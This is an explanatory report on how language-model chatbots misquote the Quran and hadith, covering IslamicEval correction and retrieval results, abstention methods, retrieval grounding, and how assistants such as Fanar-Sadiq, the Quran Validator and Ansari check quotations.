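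The team also gave GPT-5 the Quran and hadith as text files, along with a tool for running code. GPT-5 could search the files any number of times before deciding whether there was a match. It scored 61.04% and was much slower and more expensive than the layered search. GPT-5 is well behind the best models of late 2026, so a newer model might do better with the same tools.

### What the 67.52% baseline means

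The baseline reflects how many of the test quotations the annotators judged to have no correction. An assistant that followed the same policy would delete every wrong quotation or mark it as unverified. This is reasonable if the assistant can already tell which quotations are wrong, and it never inserts the wrong passage into an answer.

The teams' percentages fit a test set of 308 wrong quotations, made up of 172 verses and 136 hadith. The counts in this table are inferred from the percentages:

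| System | Verses right | Hadith right | Total right | Compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HUMAIN | 107 (62.21%) | 103 (75.74%) | 210 (68.18%) | +2 |
| BurhanAI, layered search | 113 (65.70%) | 92 (67.65%) | 205 (66.56%) | −3 |
| BurhanAI, GPT-5 with tools | Not reported | Not reported | 188 (61.04%) | −20 |
| No corrections | Not reported | Not reported | 208 (67.52%) | 0 |

The baseline doesn't quite fit, since 208 out of 308 is 67.53%. If the inference is right, HUMAIN's system beat the baseline by two quotations, which could easily be chance.

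Both teams did better on hadith than on verses. This contradicts the organisers' general statement that systems consistently do better on verses, but it doesn't show that hadith are easier to repair. More of the wrong hadith may have been invented, in which case offering no correction would have been right more often. We can't tell from the scores whether this was the case, because the organisers don't give separate baselines for verses and hadith.

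### How a system can make repairs and gain nothing

On these figures, the baseline gets the 208 uncorrectable quotations right and the other 100 wrong. A system gains a point on the baseline each time it repairs one of the 100, and loses a point each time it attaches a genuine verse or hadith to one of the 208:

points above baseline = correct repairs − genuine texts attached to inventions

HUMAIN's two extra points could have come from very different systems:

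| Correct repairs, out of 100 | Genuine texts attached to inventions, out of 208 | Total right |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 210 |
| 50 | 48 | 210 |
| 90 | 88 | 210 |

The system in the top row is almost useless but harmless. The one in the bottom row repairs nearly everything that can be repaired, but it also replaces 88 invented quotations with genuine texts that the chatbot was not quoting. Neither team reports these two numbers, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to how the real systems perform.

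Choosing the wrong verse for a repairable quotation doesn't affect the comparison, because the baseline also gets that quotation wrong. But a wrong replacement can be worse for readers than none. The replacement is genuine scripture, so a reader who looks it up will find that the wording is correct, even if the verse is unrelated to the claim it is supposed to support.

### Leaving the hard cases undecided

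The abstention method of Rushdi and colleagues lets a system leave a quotation undecided so that a person can check it. A system that instead declares a quotation uncorrectable has made a decision, which can be wrong.

They combined outputs that others had released with their own new runs, using models from different families, for seven runs per quotation. They then measured the share of runs that disagreed with the most common answer. For example, if six runs return 112:1 and one finds no source, one run in seven (14%) disagrees, so the system would probably accept 112:1. If three runs return 112:1, two return 6:19 and two find no source, four in seven disagree, and the system should abstain.

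The system needs a threshold for how much disagreement to allow. Rushdi and colleagues chose it with a Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard way to calculate how high the true error rate could plausibly be, given the errors in a sample. The simplest case is a sample with no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of accepting 50 answers without a single error is:

(1 − *p*)^50

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so a perfect record on 50 accepted answers is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 5.8%. With three errors in 50, or 94% accuracy, the same method gives an upper limit of about 14.8%.

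Trying several thresholds and keeping the best one makes a lucky result more likely, so the researchers also applied a correction called a union bound. With five possible thresholds, for example, each would need 99% confidence to give 95% confidence overall. The limit for 50 answers without an error would then rise from 5.8% to about 8.8%.

When the system abstained on 14% of the quotations in the correction task's development data, its accuracy on the rest passed the competition's leaderboard score. When it abstained on 44%, its accuracy on the rest reached 94%. At that rate, out of 100 wrong quotations, it would decide about 53 correctly and three incorrectly, and leave 44 undecided. HUMAIN's test score corresponds to 68 right decisions and 32 wrong ones. For scripture, many people would prefer the system that makes three mistakes, if someone deals with the other 44 quotations.

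The comparison is rough because the correct answers for the test data aren't public, so Rushdi and colleagues could use only the development data. HUMAIN's system scored 72.74% on that data, more than four points above its test score, so the development quotations may have been easier.

The 94% accuracy also covers both repairing quotations and identifying those with no source. If the seven runs agreed mostly on quotations with no source, the system could reach a high accuracy while repairing very few. Separate figures for the two would matter as much here as they do for HUMAIN.

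Agreement between models doesn't prove that a correction is right, either. Models that learned from much of the same Arabic text may all match an invented verse to the same famous one. The bound accounts for these shared mistakes only at the rate they occur in the calibration data, which came from six small chatbots. A developer using the method with another chatbot would need new examples to set the threshold, and seven runs for each quotation.

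### Results from 2026

As of early December 2026, results for the correction task (subtask 3) in the second IslamicEval seem hard to find, so there is no public evidence yet that correction has improved. The abstract of the organisers' overview, on the ACL Anthology author page *Rana Malhas*, includes no scores. According to the abstract, sixteen teams reached the final phase across the four subtasks, and the training set was much larger than before.

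More training data should help systems decide whether a source exists, since the 2025 teams had few reliable examples of that decision. The 13-billion-parameter limit may matter less, because HUMAIN's correction method needs only a small reranker and searching a stored text doesn't require a large model. Any new scores will still need to be compared with those of a program that corrects nothing.

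### Is it better to prevent errors than to repair them?

Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent misquotation while the chatbot is writing, for example by giving it authentic source text, instead of correcting the answer afterwards. Their argument is strong for invented quotations. Even a perfect correction system could have restored only about 100 of the 308 test quotations, and deleting the rest would have left claims without the quotations offered as evidence. A chatbot given the sources might find a real verse that supports the claim, or might not make the claim at all.

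The argument is weaker for small slips. The competition's scores probably understate how well systems repair them, because the exact-match rule can reject a genuine version of a hadith. The set of errors is also unusual, because about 54% of the incorrect quotations in the full dataset came from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, which got almost every quotation wrong. A better chatbot may invent less and make more of the one-word mistakes that are easy to trace. If so, a larger share of errors would have a correction, and automatic repair would become more useful even with the same methods.

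Prevention doesn't remove the need for checking either. One of the six chatbots, a Gemma model that could search for sources before answering, still got about 18% of its verses and 37% of its hadith wrong. Prevention also can't help with sermons, articles and posts already published. For those, a cautious editor could accept an automatic correction when the wording is very close and the cited reference agrees, and look up everything else by hand.

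## Does retrieving the source text first prevent misquotation?

Retrieving the source text makes misquotation less common but doesn't prevent it. The technique, called retrieval grounding or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds relevant source texts to the model's input before it answers. The model can then copy a verse instead of reconstructing it from memory. This works only if the search finds the right verse and the model copies it accurately.

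### From the question to the quotation

Suppose a user asks which angels the Quran mentions. Malhas, Mansour and Elsayed (2023), in *Qur’an QA 2023 Shared Task*, use this question as an example. A typical system handles it in four steps:

1. **Divide the sources.** Developers do this in advance. Malhas and colleagues divided the Quran into 1,266 passages, each on one topic, while other systems store every verse separately.
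2. **Search.** A program compares the question with every passage, by shared words, by embeddings or by both, and keeps the closest few.
3. **Fill the prompt.** The program gives the model these passages, the question, and an instruction to answer from the passages.
4. **Write the answer.** The model writes its answer and quotes the passages it considers relevant.

One correct passage for the angels question is 2:97–101, which names Gabriel and Michael. Another is 2:87–88, which mentions the Holy Spirit, whom Muslims usually identify with Gabriel. The second passage doesn't contain the word "angel", so a keyword search would probably miss it.

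*Ansari* argues that a model using retrieval can cite only what it has retrieved, so the stored texts limit what the system may assert. That is true only if something enforces the limit. The model still has everything it learned in training, and it still writes one word or part of a word at a time. Having the verse in the prompt makes the correct next word much more likely, but the wording can still change in several ways:

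- The model can add a verse from memory that the search didn't return.
- It can shorten a verse, merge it with the next one, or give it its neighbour's number. The 1,266 passages contain about five verses each on average, so the neighbours are usually in the prompt too.
- If the stored text has no diacritics, the model has to supply any vowels from memory.
- If the program divides the text by length, it can cut a verse in two. Al Adel and colleagues used pieces of 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words) that overlap by 400, so most verses near a cut should appear whole in at least one piece.

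These risks remain even with good search results. The survey *Islamic Large Language Models* (Mouhoub, 2026) cites RAGTruth, a general collection of answers written from retrieved text, in which annotators still found errors in individual words.

### The Gemma comparison

The closest test of retrieval's effect on quotations comes from the answers that Mubarak and colleagues collected for IslamicEval 2025. They included a fine-tuned Gemma-2-9b model both without and with retrieval. The per-answer figures below follow from their totals:

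| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 251 | 246 |
| Average words per answer | 153 | 742 |
| Verses quoted | 548 | 1,634 |
| Verses correct | 65.33% | 82.01% |
| Wrong verses per answer | 0.76 | 1.20 |
| Hadith quoted | 372 | 467 |
| Hadith correct | 38.17% | 63.17% |
| Wrong hadith per answer | 0.92 | 0.70 |

With retrieval, each quoted verse was about half as likely to be wrong. But the model quoted three times as many verses, so the average answer contained more wrong ones. For hadith, both the error rate and the number of wrong quotations per answer fell. Counting verses and hadith together, wrong quotations rose from 1.67 to 1.89 per answer.

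The retrieval version is safer for someone who copies one verse from an answer, but someone who reads the whole answer will see slightly more wrong quotations. Its answers are much longer, so the errors are further apart, at about one every 390 words instead of one every 90.

The comparison is uncontrolled, because the answers differ in more than the source of their wording. The retrieval answers are almost five times as long, and they may quote different verses, which could be easier or harder to quote correctly. The competition also counted incomplete quotations as wrong, so some of the improvement may come from the model seeing where each verse ends. The five unanswered questions are only 2% of the total, so they can't explain much of the difference.

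A fairer test would give one model the same questions with and without passages, and ask for the same number of quotations each time. It would also record whether the correct text was in the prompt whenever the model misquoted. If the text was there, the model copied it badly, and ordinary software could fix the problem by inserting the stored text. If it wasn't, either the search failed or the model didn't follow its instructions. The published totals don't separate these cases.

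Gemma with retrieval was also less accurate on verses than ALLaM-7B, which got 84.06% right without retrieval and averaged 0.70 wrong verses per answer. For hadith, Gemma with retrieval was the most accurate of the six models, ahead of ALLaM at 59.33%. These results are consistent with retrieval helping most where a model's memory is weakest.

### Looking up a verse by number

Retrieval is most reliable when the needed verse has already been identified. Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, tested how often models could reproduce Quran verses exactly. Most small open models did so less than 1% of the time, and the best commercial models reached 69%. In preliminary results, small models given tools to fetch verses from a database with SQL queries were more than 95% accurate.

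This is stronger evidence about wording than the Gemma comparison, because the test was directly about the text of verses. It also shows that a small model with a database can do better than a much larger one working from memory. The 69% is well below the 98% or more that leading models scored in *IslamicMMLU*, where they only had to recognise the right answer among several options.

A database returns the same stored text for a verse every time, so the remaining errors probably come from the model. It might request the wrong verse, fail to use the tool, or change the text while copying it. But most users ask what the Quran says about something rather than asking for a verse by number, so the system first has to find a verse that answers them.

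### How researchers measure the search

The usual measure of how well a system finds passages is mean average precision, or MAP. The score is higher when the system finds more of the relevant passages and puts them nearer the top of its list. MAP@10 covers only the first ten results.

Suppose three passages answer the question about angels, and a system puts one of them first, another fourth, and misses the third. At each correct result, the calculation takes the share of results so far that are correct. That is 1/1 at the first position and 2/4 at the fourth. The missing passage adds nothing:

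average precision = (1/1 + 2/4 + 0) / 3 = 0.50

A second question has only one correct passage, which the system ranks fifth, so its average precision is 1/5, or 0.20. MAP is the mean of the average precision scores for all questions, which here is (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.35.

A chatbot that received the top five results would have had a correct passage for both questions, even though the MAP score is only 0.35. A system that found every correct passage for 35% of questions and none for the rest could get the same score. The score also falls when a question has more correct passages than the list can hold. If 20 passages answer a question, a list of ten scores only 0.50 even when all ten are correct. MAP therefore doesn't measure how often a chatbot would have a suitable verse to quote.

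### From Qur'an QA 2023 to IslamicEval 2025

Qur'an QA 2023 tested systems on the 1,266 Quran passages. Nine teams took part, and the best, from Tanta University in Egypt, had a MAP@10 of 0.2506. The organisers' baseline, BM25, scored 0.0904, and only three teams beat it. BM25 is a standard method that ranks passages by the words they share with the question, giving rare words more weight. Users ask questions in modern Arabic, while the Quran often expresses the same ideas in different words.

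Two teams used the same OpenAI embeddings, but one scored 0.1995 and the other 0.0643. The higher score came from translating the question into English, searching an English translation of the Quran, and reranking the results. A chatbot can use this method to find a verse, but it then has to fetch the Arabic text by verse number, because translating the English back into Arabic would produce invented wording.

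Task 2 of IslamicEval 2025 added the hadith in al-Zubaidi's abridgement of Sahih al-Bukhari. The organisers wrote 71 new questions, 23 of them reworded from questions asked by users of the Arabic assistant Fanar, and used 51 to score the teams. The eight teams scored between 0.0116 and 0.3351. The best score was higher than in 2023, but the questions and sources were different, so the increase doesn't directly measure progress.

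Other researchers have reported higher scores after training on more questions. *Optimized Quran Passage Retrieval Using an Expanded QA Dataset* reports a MAP@10 of 0.36 after expanding the 251 questions from 2023 to 629, partly by rewording them. Salman, Moftah and Hamdi (2026) used the expanded data in *Hybrid Neural Retrieval with Generative Query Refinement for Quranic Passage Retrieval* and reached 0.4947. Their system put about 70% of the relevant passages in its top ten. If the training data included reworded versions of test questions, these scores would overstate how well the systems handle new questions.

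### How the winning system searched

The winning team in 2025 was called Burhan, a different team from BurhanAI. One of its members, Watheq Mansour, was also among the competition's organisers. Kotit, Mansour and colleagues (2025), in *Burhan at IslamicEval*, describe a system that uses language models at almost every stage:

1. GPT-4o reads each passage and writes down the people, places, events and rulings in it, replacing vague references with explicit ones. The system adds these facts to the passage.
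2. GPT-4.1 rewords the user's question.
3. An OpenAI embedding model finds the 20 closest Quran passages and the 20 closest hadith.
4. GPT-4o puts the 40 results in order of relevance.
5. GPT-4o judges whether each passage answers the question. If none does, the system returns nothing.

The team measured the effect of each addition on the training and development questions, using only the Quran because those questions had no marked hadith:

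| System | MAP@10 |
|---|---|
| Embedding search alone | 0.2761 |
| With added facts | 0.2944 |
| With the question reworded as well | 0.3065 |
| With GPT-4o reordering the results as well | 0.4079 |
| With the check for an answer as well | 0.4682 |

Most of the improvement came from the last two stages, in which a language model reads the question and passages together. Adding synonyms to the question lowered the score, whichever of three models supplied them. Rewording the question lowered the full system's score on these questions (it scored 0.4811 without rewording) but raised its test score from 0.3021 to 0.3351.

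The added facts help the search, but they could cause a new kind of misquotation. GPT-4o wrote them, and the system stores them alongside scripture, so a chatbot given the combined text could quote GPT-4o's summary as part of a verse. A developer using this method should search the expanded text but give the chatbot only the original.

Burhan's score fell by more than a quarter from the development questions to the test. The drop was larger for Al Adel and colleagues, who let GPT-5 reword its searches and run as many as it needed. Their system scored 0.6199 on the training and development questions but 0.2807 on the test. Its score for Quran passages alone also fell, from 0.5761 to 0.3257, so the new hadith don't explain the drop. The older questions and answers had been public since 2023, so some may have been in GPT-5's training data. The new questions may also have been harder.

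### Questions with no answer

Of the 251 questions in Qur'an QA 2023, 37 have no answer in the Quran. For each of these, a system gets full marks if it returns nothing and zero if it returns anything. If the test set had the same share of such questions, a program that never returned a passage would have scored about 0.15, beating the BM25 baseline and most of the teams.

Questions that the Quran doesn't address matter for quotation because an ordinary search returns results even when none are relevant. If a chatbot receives the five closest verses to such a question, it may present an unrelated verse as evidence or misquote a more suitable-sounding one from memory. It needs a way to recognise when the search has found nothing relevant.

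One method is to set a minimum relevance score, but the right minimum is hard to choose. When Salman and colleagues raised theirs from 6.0 to 6.5 on the development questions, a related measure, based on the position of the first correct passage, dropped from 0.3486 to 0.2973. They settled on 4.0, which scored slightly lower than 6.0 but seemed more stable. Burhan's method of asking GPT-4o about each passage avoids a numerical minimum but costs more.

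### Experts disagree about what counts as an answer

The 2025 scores also depend on judgements on which specialists often disagreed. Three specialists labelled each passage as a direct answer, an indirect answer, relevant but not an answer, or irrelevant. Mubarak and colleagues used the majority label, asked a fourth specialist to settle ties, and gave credit only for direct answers. A system could therefore lose points for a passage that one of the three specialists considered a direct answer.

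The specialists may also have left some correct passages unlabeled. After the competition, they checked more of the teams' results but skipped passages that appeared only once in the pool. A system that found a correct passage all the others missed might get no credit for it.

The test had 51 questions, so each one accounts for about 0.02 of the final score. Burhan led BurhanAI by 0.054, less than the gain from getting three more questions completely right. The test therefore provides good evidence that Burhan's search is better than those of the weakest systems, but much weaker evidence that it is better than the runner-up's.

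### Letting the model search again

In standard retrieval, the program searches once and the model must use the results. *From RAG to Agentic RAG for Faithful Islamic Question Answering* (Bhatia, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) compared this with agentic retrieval, in which the model decides what to look up. The model could search the whole Quran by meaning, search one surah, read a verse by number, or get information about a surah. It had one turn to gather evidence and another to answer.

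The researchers tested the models on IslamicFaithQA, a set of 3,810 questions in Arabic and English. They took difficult questions from existing datasets and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them so that each had one short answer. More than two fifths concern inheritance or other Islamic law. GPT-4.1 also marked the models' answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and agreed with human judges on 79% of a sample of 200.

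The table gives the percentage of correct answers in Arabic. Each training column builds on the one before it, and the last column replaces the single search with agentic retrieval:

| Model | Original | Trained on examples | Trained with rewards | Single search | Agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 42.70 | 45.20 | 43.90 | 46.42 | Not reported |
| Fanar-1-9B | 34.50 | 40.80 | 42.90 | 47.90 | Not reported |
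| Qwen3-4B | 15.80 | 25.90 | 27.35 | 35.20 | 49.60 |
| Fanar-2-27B | 50.40 | Not trained | Not trained | 52.50 | 54.40 |

Agentic retrieval raised Qwen3-4B's score by 14.4 points over a single search. The small model almost matched the original Fanar-2-27B, which is nearly seven times its size. But Fanar-2-27B gained only 1.9 points in Arabic, and other models may not benefit as much as Qwen did.

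The effect of a single search on Fanar-2-27B is even less certain. It added 2.1 points, but the paper gives the original model's Arabic score as 48.20 in another table, and the two scores for that model differ by more than 2.1 points.

The search was probably a weak point. Bhatia and colleagues used a model from the multilingual E5 family to find verses. In Kotit and colleagues' tests, a larger E5 model had a MAP@10 of 0.1814, compared with 0.2761 for the OpenAI model. Salman and colleagues also found that E5 did badly on the Quran without further training. A better search might have produced larger gains, particularly for models that could search only once.

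These results measure whether answers are correct, so they are only indirect evidence about the accuracy of quotations. In one example, Qwen with agentic retrieval answers that the time for the dawn prayer begins at true dawn and cites Quran 2:187. GPT-4.1 can grade this answer as correct without being given any of the verse's text. It is instructed to grade only meaning, so an answer could also pass if its quotation had a wrong vowel or a missing phrase.

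The scores also don't show whether retrieval reduced the number of incorrect answers. In Arabic, the original Qwen3-4B answered 15.8% of questions correctly and 45.3% incorrectly, and didn't attempt the other 38.9%. With agentic retrieval, it answered 49.6% correctly. Bhatia and colleagues report the incorrect and unattempted shares only for the original models, so the extra correct answers could have replaced incorrect answers, unattempted ones or both.

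### Training a model to use its sources

Before adding retrieval, Bhatia and colleagues trained the three smaller models in two stages. The first used 25,000 examples, produced with the help of a language model, that each contained a question, a chain of reasoning based on the Quran and hadith, and an answer. This raised Qwen's Arabic score by 10.1 points, Fanar-1's by 6.3 and ALLaM's by 2.5.

The second stage used 5,000 questions with reference answers. The model wrote answers, a language model scored each from 0 to 10, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The researchers call this preference data, although it doesn't consist of pairs of answers that people ranked. This stage had a smaller effect, adding 2.1 points for Fanar-1 and 1.5 for Qwen in Arabic, and lowering ALLaM's score by 1.3.

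The training didn't specifically reward exact quotation. The judge's instructions cover accuracy, clarity, completeness and appropriateness, but don't include comparing quoted verses with the standard text. Bhatia and colleagues say the judge uses the reference answer, but the prompt they print contains only the question and the model's answer. A judge that relied on its own memory could give a high score to a convincing misquotation.

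Even the reference answers can contain small citation errors. One describes the barrier that Dhu al-Qarnayn builds in surah 18, which his enemies can't break through and which God will one day level. It cites 18:98–99, but the enemies' failure to break through is described in 18:97.

A program could instead calculate part of the reward, giving a model full marks only if every verse it quotes matches the stored text. This check would take little compute and target misquotation directly. The reward would also have to include a score for usefulness, because otherwise the model could get full marks by quoting nothing.

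### Where retrieval helps less

The benefit of retrieval varies with the model and language. In English, ALLaM's score on IslamicFaithQA barely changed after a single search, going from 35.20% to 35.10%. Fanar-1 gained about one point but still finished below its original score, because the earlier training had made its English answers worse. The stored verses were in Arabic, so the search had to match text across languages.

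Bhatia and colleagues describe earlier results on retrieval from the Quran as mixed, citing a study of 13 open models by Khalila and colleagues. Success depended on both the model's ability and the quality of the search.

The stored texts also have to contain the information needed to answer the question. A collection of Quran verses can't supply the wording of a hadith, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their system is at a disadvantage on questions best answered from hadith or legal works. For questions about the meaning of old words, a dictionary may be more useful than scripture. *Grounding Arabic LLMs in the Doha Historical Dictionary* (2026) reports that Fanar and ALLaM averaged 87% on questions about the language of the Quran and hadith with access to dictionary entries. But understanding a word in a verse doesn't ensure that a model will quote the verse correctly.

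The safest way to get exact wording is to have the model give only a verse number and let ordinary software insert the text, as suggested earlier for corrections. The model can still choose the wrong verse, but it can't change the words. According to Mouhoub, the assistant *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) has a dedicated tool for exact verse lookup.

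## How do working Islamic assistants check scripture before showing it?

Some assistants take verses straight from a database, and some compare the model's quotations with a stored copy of the Quran. Others tell the model to quote only what a search has found, and rely on the model to copy it correctly. The first two methods are mostly limited to the Quran.

### Who writes the words of the verse?

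The assistants differ mainly in how much scripture the language model writes itself. There are three common designs:

- **Insertion:** The model names a reference, such as 112:1, and ordinary software inserts the stored text.
- **Tag and check:** The model writes out the verse and puts a tag around it. Software compares the tagged words with the stored text, then replaces or flags any that are wrong.
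- **Free quotation:** The model receives passages from a search and quotes them in its own answer. No software compares the quotations with the passages afterwards.

Tasneef AI, an add-on for Google Workspace, is a simple example of insertion. Its AI only searches for verses, and the software inserts the one the user picks. Similarly, Elnawasany's voice assistant plays a human recitation when someone asks to hear a verse, because synthetic voices don't reliably follow the rules of Quranic pronunciation.

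The agent that Bhatia and colleagues tested uses free quotation, since it looks up verses but then writes the whole answer itself.

### Fanar-Sadiq

Fanar-Sadiq, from the Qatar Computing Research Institute, uses different designs for different questions. It replaced an assistant that used the same search-and-answer process for every question, according to *Fanar 2.0* (2026), a report on the wider Fanar platform. People used Fanar-Sadiq about 1.9 million times in less than a year.

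A small program first decides whether a question is about Islam. A language model then sorts the Islamic questions into nine categories, such as legal rulings, Quran retrieval, general knowledge and prayer times. In a test on 700 real questions, it chose the right category for 90.1%. GPT-5 and Gemini scored 89.3% and 89.7% without any examples to learn from.

The other 69 or so questions went to the wrong category. If a request for a verse goes to the general-knowledge route, the model itself may write the verse.

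Within the Quran category, another model sorts the requests again:

| Type of request | Example | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Specific verse | "What does verse 2:255 say?" | Verse lookup |
| Full surah | "Write Surah Al-Fatiha" | Database query |
| Statistics | "How many verses in Surah Al-Baqarah?" | Database query |
| Interpretation | "What does the Quran say about patience?" | A model, using retrieved verses and other texts |

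The verse lookup is a clear example of insertion. It accepts references such as "2:275", "Al-Baqarah 275" and "last 3 verses of Al-Baqarah". It identifies the surah number, checks that the verse exists, fetches the Uthmani text with its diacritics, and adds a link to the verse on Quran.com. A request for a verse that doesn't exist, such as 108:4, should produce an error message.

The lookup tolerates misspelled surah names by accepting the closest name if its confidence is above 0.6. A bad misspelling could therefore make it return a correctly worded verse from the wrong surah, though the link would show the user which verse it was.

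For whole surahs and statistics, a small model translates the request into a query in SQL, the standard database language. In a test on questions from Fanar's usage logs, it got the right result for all 62 requests to retrieve or filter verses. It got 57 of 74 counting questions right without worked examples, and 70 with five examples. The results are correct only if the query matches the request, although *Fanar-Sadiq* describes them as guaranteed to be exact.

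The test compares database results, not the final answers. After the query, another language model turns the results into ordinary prose, unless they are longer than 8,000 characters. This model could therefore change the wording of a short surah that the database had returned correctly, and the test wouldn't detect the change.

For legal questions, the model writes an answer from retrieved documents, 12 by default. Its instructions are to call the verse lookup when it needs exact wording and to add a numbered tag for each source. Once the answer is complete, a program matches each tag to its document but doesn't check that the quoted words occur there. The model decides when to use the lookup, so it could still write a verse from memory.

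*Fanar-Sadiq* lists "quotation validation" among the system's features, and *Fanar 2.0* shows an example of the system validating a verse. The technical appendix explains the lookup and the citation tags but describes no separate method for comparing a finished quotation with the standard text, so it is unclear whether the system would detect a wrong vowel or what it would do if it found one.

Hadith quotations have less protection. The system searches the six major collections, but the model writes the quotations itself, and the developers list stronger hadith validation as future work. They already insert stored text for supplications, many of which come from hadith. If a user asks what to say before sleeping, the model picks a matching occasion from a numbered list, and the software returns the Arabic text, translation and reference.

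### What Fanar-Sadiq's test score measures

On IslamicFaithQA, a set of questions with short reference answers, Fanar-Sadiq got 65.4% right. The best general model in the comparison, Gemini 3 Pro, got 56.6%, and GPT-5 got 51.2%. The general models had no search or other tools, so the test compares a complete system with models working from memory. It doesn't measure how much the verse lookup or quotation validation contributed.

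GPT-4.1 again graded only meaning, so an answer could count as correct even if it misquoted a verse. A direct test would run Fanar-Sadiq with and without its quotation check, keep everything else the same, and count the wrong quotations in each set of answers.

Fanar-Sadiq leads on IslamicFaithQA, but not on every kind of Islamic question. Across five benchmarks, it averaged 76.5%, compared with 79.6% for Gemini 3 Pro.

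Users liked 77.4% of the 6,441 answers they rated, but these ratings can't replace a quotation test because someone who doesn't know a verse by heart could easily like an answer that misquotes it.

### The Quran Validator

Yazin Alirhayim's Quran Validator is open-source software that lets developers add tag and check to almost any chatbot. It tells the model to put each verse between two tags, the first of which gives the reference. For 112:1, the opening tag contains `quran ref="112:1"`, and the text between the tags should be:

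قُلْ هُوَ ٱللَّهُ أَحَدٌ

According to its documentation on Pkg Stats, the software looks for quotations in three ways. It checks the tagged text first, then Arabic text after phrases such as "Allah says". Finally, it scans the remaining Arabic for anything that resembles a verse and warns the developer about possible matches. It sorts the matches into tiers, each with a confidence score:

| Match | What it means | Confidence |
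|---|---|---|
| Exact | Every character is the same | 1.0 |
| Normalised | The texts match once the software removes diacritics | About 0.95 |
| Partial | The quotation is part of a verse, or contains one | 0.7–0.9 |
| Fuzzy | The texts are similar but not the same | 0.8 or higher |
| None | No verse is close enough | 0 |

By default, the software accepts a fuzzy match with a confidence of at least 0.85 and automatically replaces a misquoted verse with the stored text. If a chatbot writes *wahid* instead of *ahad* in 112:1, the similarity is about 0.93, so the software should correct the verse.

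Some kinds of lenient matching are safer when the software automatically replaces the model's quotation with the stored text. A normalised match ignores diacritics, so it would accept Quran 9:3 with a vowel error that changes the meaning to God disowning His Messenger. If the software only marked the quotation as correct, readers would still see the error. Replacing the quotation removes the error even though the software never detected it.

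Replacing a quotation is riskier with fuzzy matches, because an invented verse may resemble a real one. Partial matches also need care, because a developer who approved all of them would let through Quran 4:43 cut off after "prayer", so that it seems to forbid praying.

A PHP version of the software, adapted by other programmers and available on Packagist, accepts only exact and normalised matches, and replaces a quotation only if it finds one. It would therefore flag 112:1 with *wahid* as invalid instead of correcting it. This version can't match an invented quotation to a merely similar verse, but it leaves more errors uncorrected.

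The PHP version can also identify words that don't occur in the Quran. That would catch some invented wording, but not *wahid*, which occurs in 6:19 and other verses.

PolyKhateeb's *Ijaza* is a Python version for a system that transcribes and translates sermons as the preacher speaks. Speech recognition delivers the text in pieces, so the software keeps the last few words of each piece in case a verse continues in the next. An optional setting treats confusion between similar-sounding letters as a minor error. For example, confusing the two Arabic letters for *s* counts as 0.3 of an error instead of 1.

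That setting makes sense for sermons, where the preacher probably said the right letter and the software transcribed it incorrectly. Using it to approve a chatbot's answers would be a mistake, because a chatbot that writes the wrong letter has misquoted the verse. PolyKhateeb also takes its English and German verse translations from published editions, so the language model doesn't have to translate the Quran.

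The original software's short description claims "100% accuracy", while the longer documentation claims only "high accuracy". Neither gives test results, and the public leaderboard that runs on the software measures how well language models quote the Quran, not how many errors the Validator misses. The software has no hadith database, so it can't check a hadith even if the model tags it.

### Ansari

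Ansari, a free-quotation assistant, had handled more than 140,000 conversations by March 2026, in over 25 languages. Its current main model is Gemini 3.5 Flash, which can make up to ten searches for each question. *Ansari* reports how often 22,081 conversations used each of its four search tools:

| Source | What the search returns | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Quran | Arabic text, English translation and verse number | 51.6% |
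| Hadith collections | Hadith with collection, number and grade | 43.8% |
| Encyclopedia of Islamic law | Passages from about 18,000 pages | 34.1% |
| Encyclopedia of Quran commentary | Explanations of particular verses | 3.2% |

The software gives the model each passage as a separate document, with its source details attached and the Arabic labelled separately from the translation, so the model can cite an exact verse number, or a hadith's collection and number. About 65% of answers cite primary sources. The other 35% aren't necessarily failures, since some messages are greetings or off-topic questions.

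Ansari's instructions tell the model to cite the Quran and hadith only from search results, and to say when it is uncertain about a hadith. But the model can fail to follow these instructions, and the published design has no step that compares the finished answer with the search results. If the model retrieves a verse and changes a word while copying it, the answer will contain the error beside a correct citation.

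A check should be fairly easy to add because the software already has the passages. It could compare each Arabic quotation with the texts retrieved in that conversation, which is much less text to search than every hadith collection. A quotation that matched none of them would be either a copying error or something the model had added from memory.

During Ramadan, people rated Ansari's answers to 34 questions and found no hallucinations. With so few questions, the true hallucination rate could still be as high as 8.4% at 95% confidence.

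On IslamicLegalBench, a test of 718 legal questions, Ansari had a hallucination rate of 21.4%, compared with 21.3% for GPT-5 and 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Ansari was using an older Gemini model, and hallucinations about law needn't involve misquoted scripture. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the developers' view that the stored texts limit what Ansari can assert.

The developers also reviewed 1,914 pieces of user feedback, of which 11.8% were negative. The most common complaints were that Ansari got stuck in loops, gave incorrect answers or didn't answer the question. It also gave one user the previous year's dates for Ramadan. The paper reports 28 serious cases as 2.7% of the feedback, but 28 out of 1,914 is 1.5%. Feedback is likely to miss misquotations, because users can report only the errors they notice.

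### Connecting a general chatbot to the Quran

People who prefer ChatGPT or Claude can use a connector to link it to a Quran database. Many of these connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets chatbots call outside tools. Tarteel offers one for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

A connector helps with Arabic quotations only if it supplies the Arabic text. Glama, a directory of connectors, lists nine tools in Tarteel's connector. They cover translations, commentary, repeated phrases, recitations and prayer times, but none is described as a plain lookup of a verse's Arabic text. One of them may return the Arabic along with other material. If none does, a chatbot could fetch an accurate translation and still write the Arabic from memory.

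Other connectors do supply the Arabic. *Quran Search Engine MCP* returns exact verses from a database and can search by dictionary form or root. WideQuran can look up a verse by number and return its Arabic text and translation, and also covers hadith and commentary. Ansari has a connector too, but it answers a whole question instead of returning a particular verse.

With all of these, the general chatbot normally writes the final answer, so the result is still free quotation. *Quran Search Engine MCP* advertises "hallucination-free access" to the Quran, which may be true of the text the tool returns, but the chatbot can change that text or answer without calling the tool.

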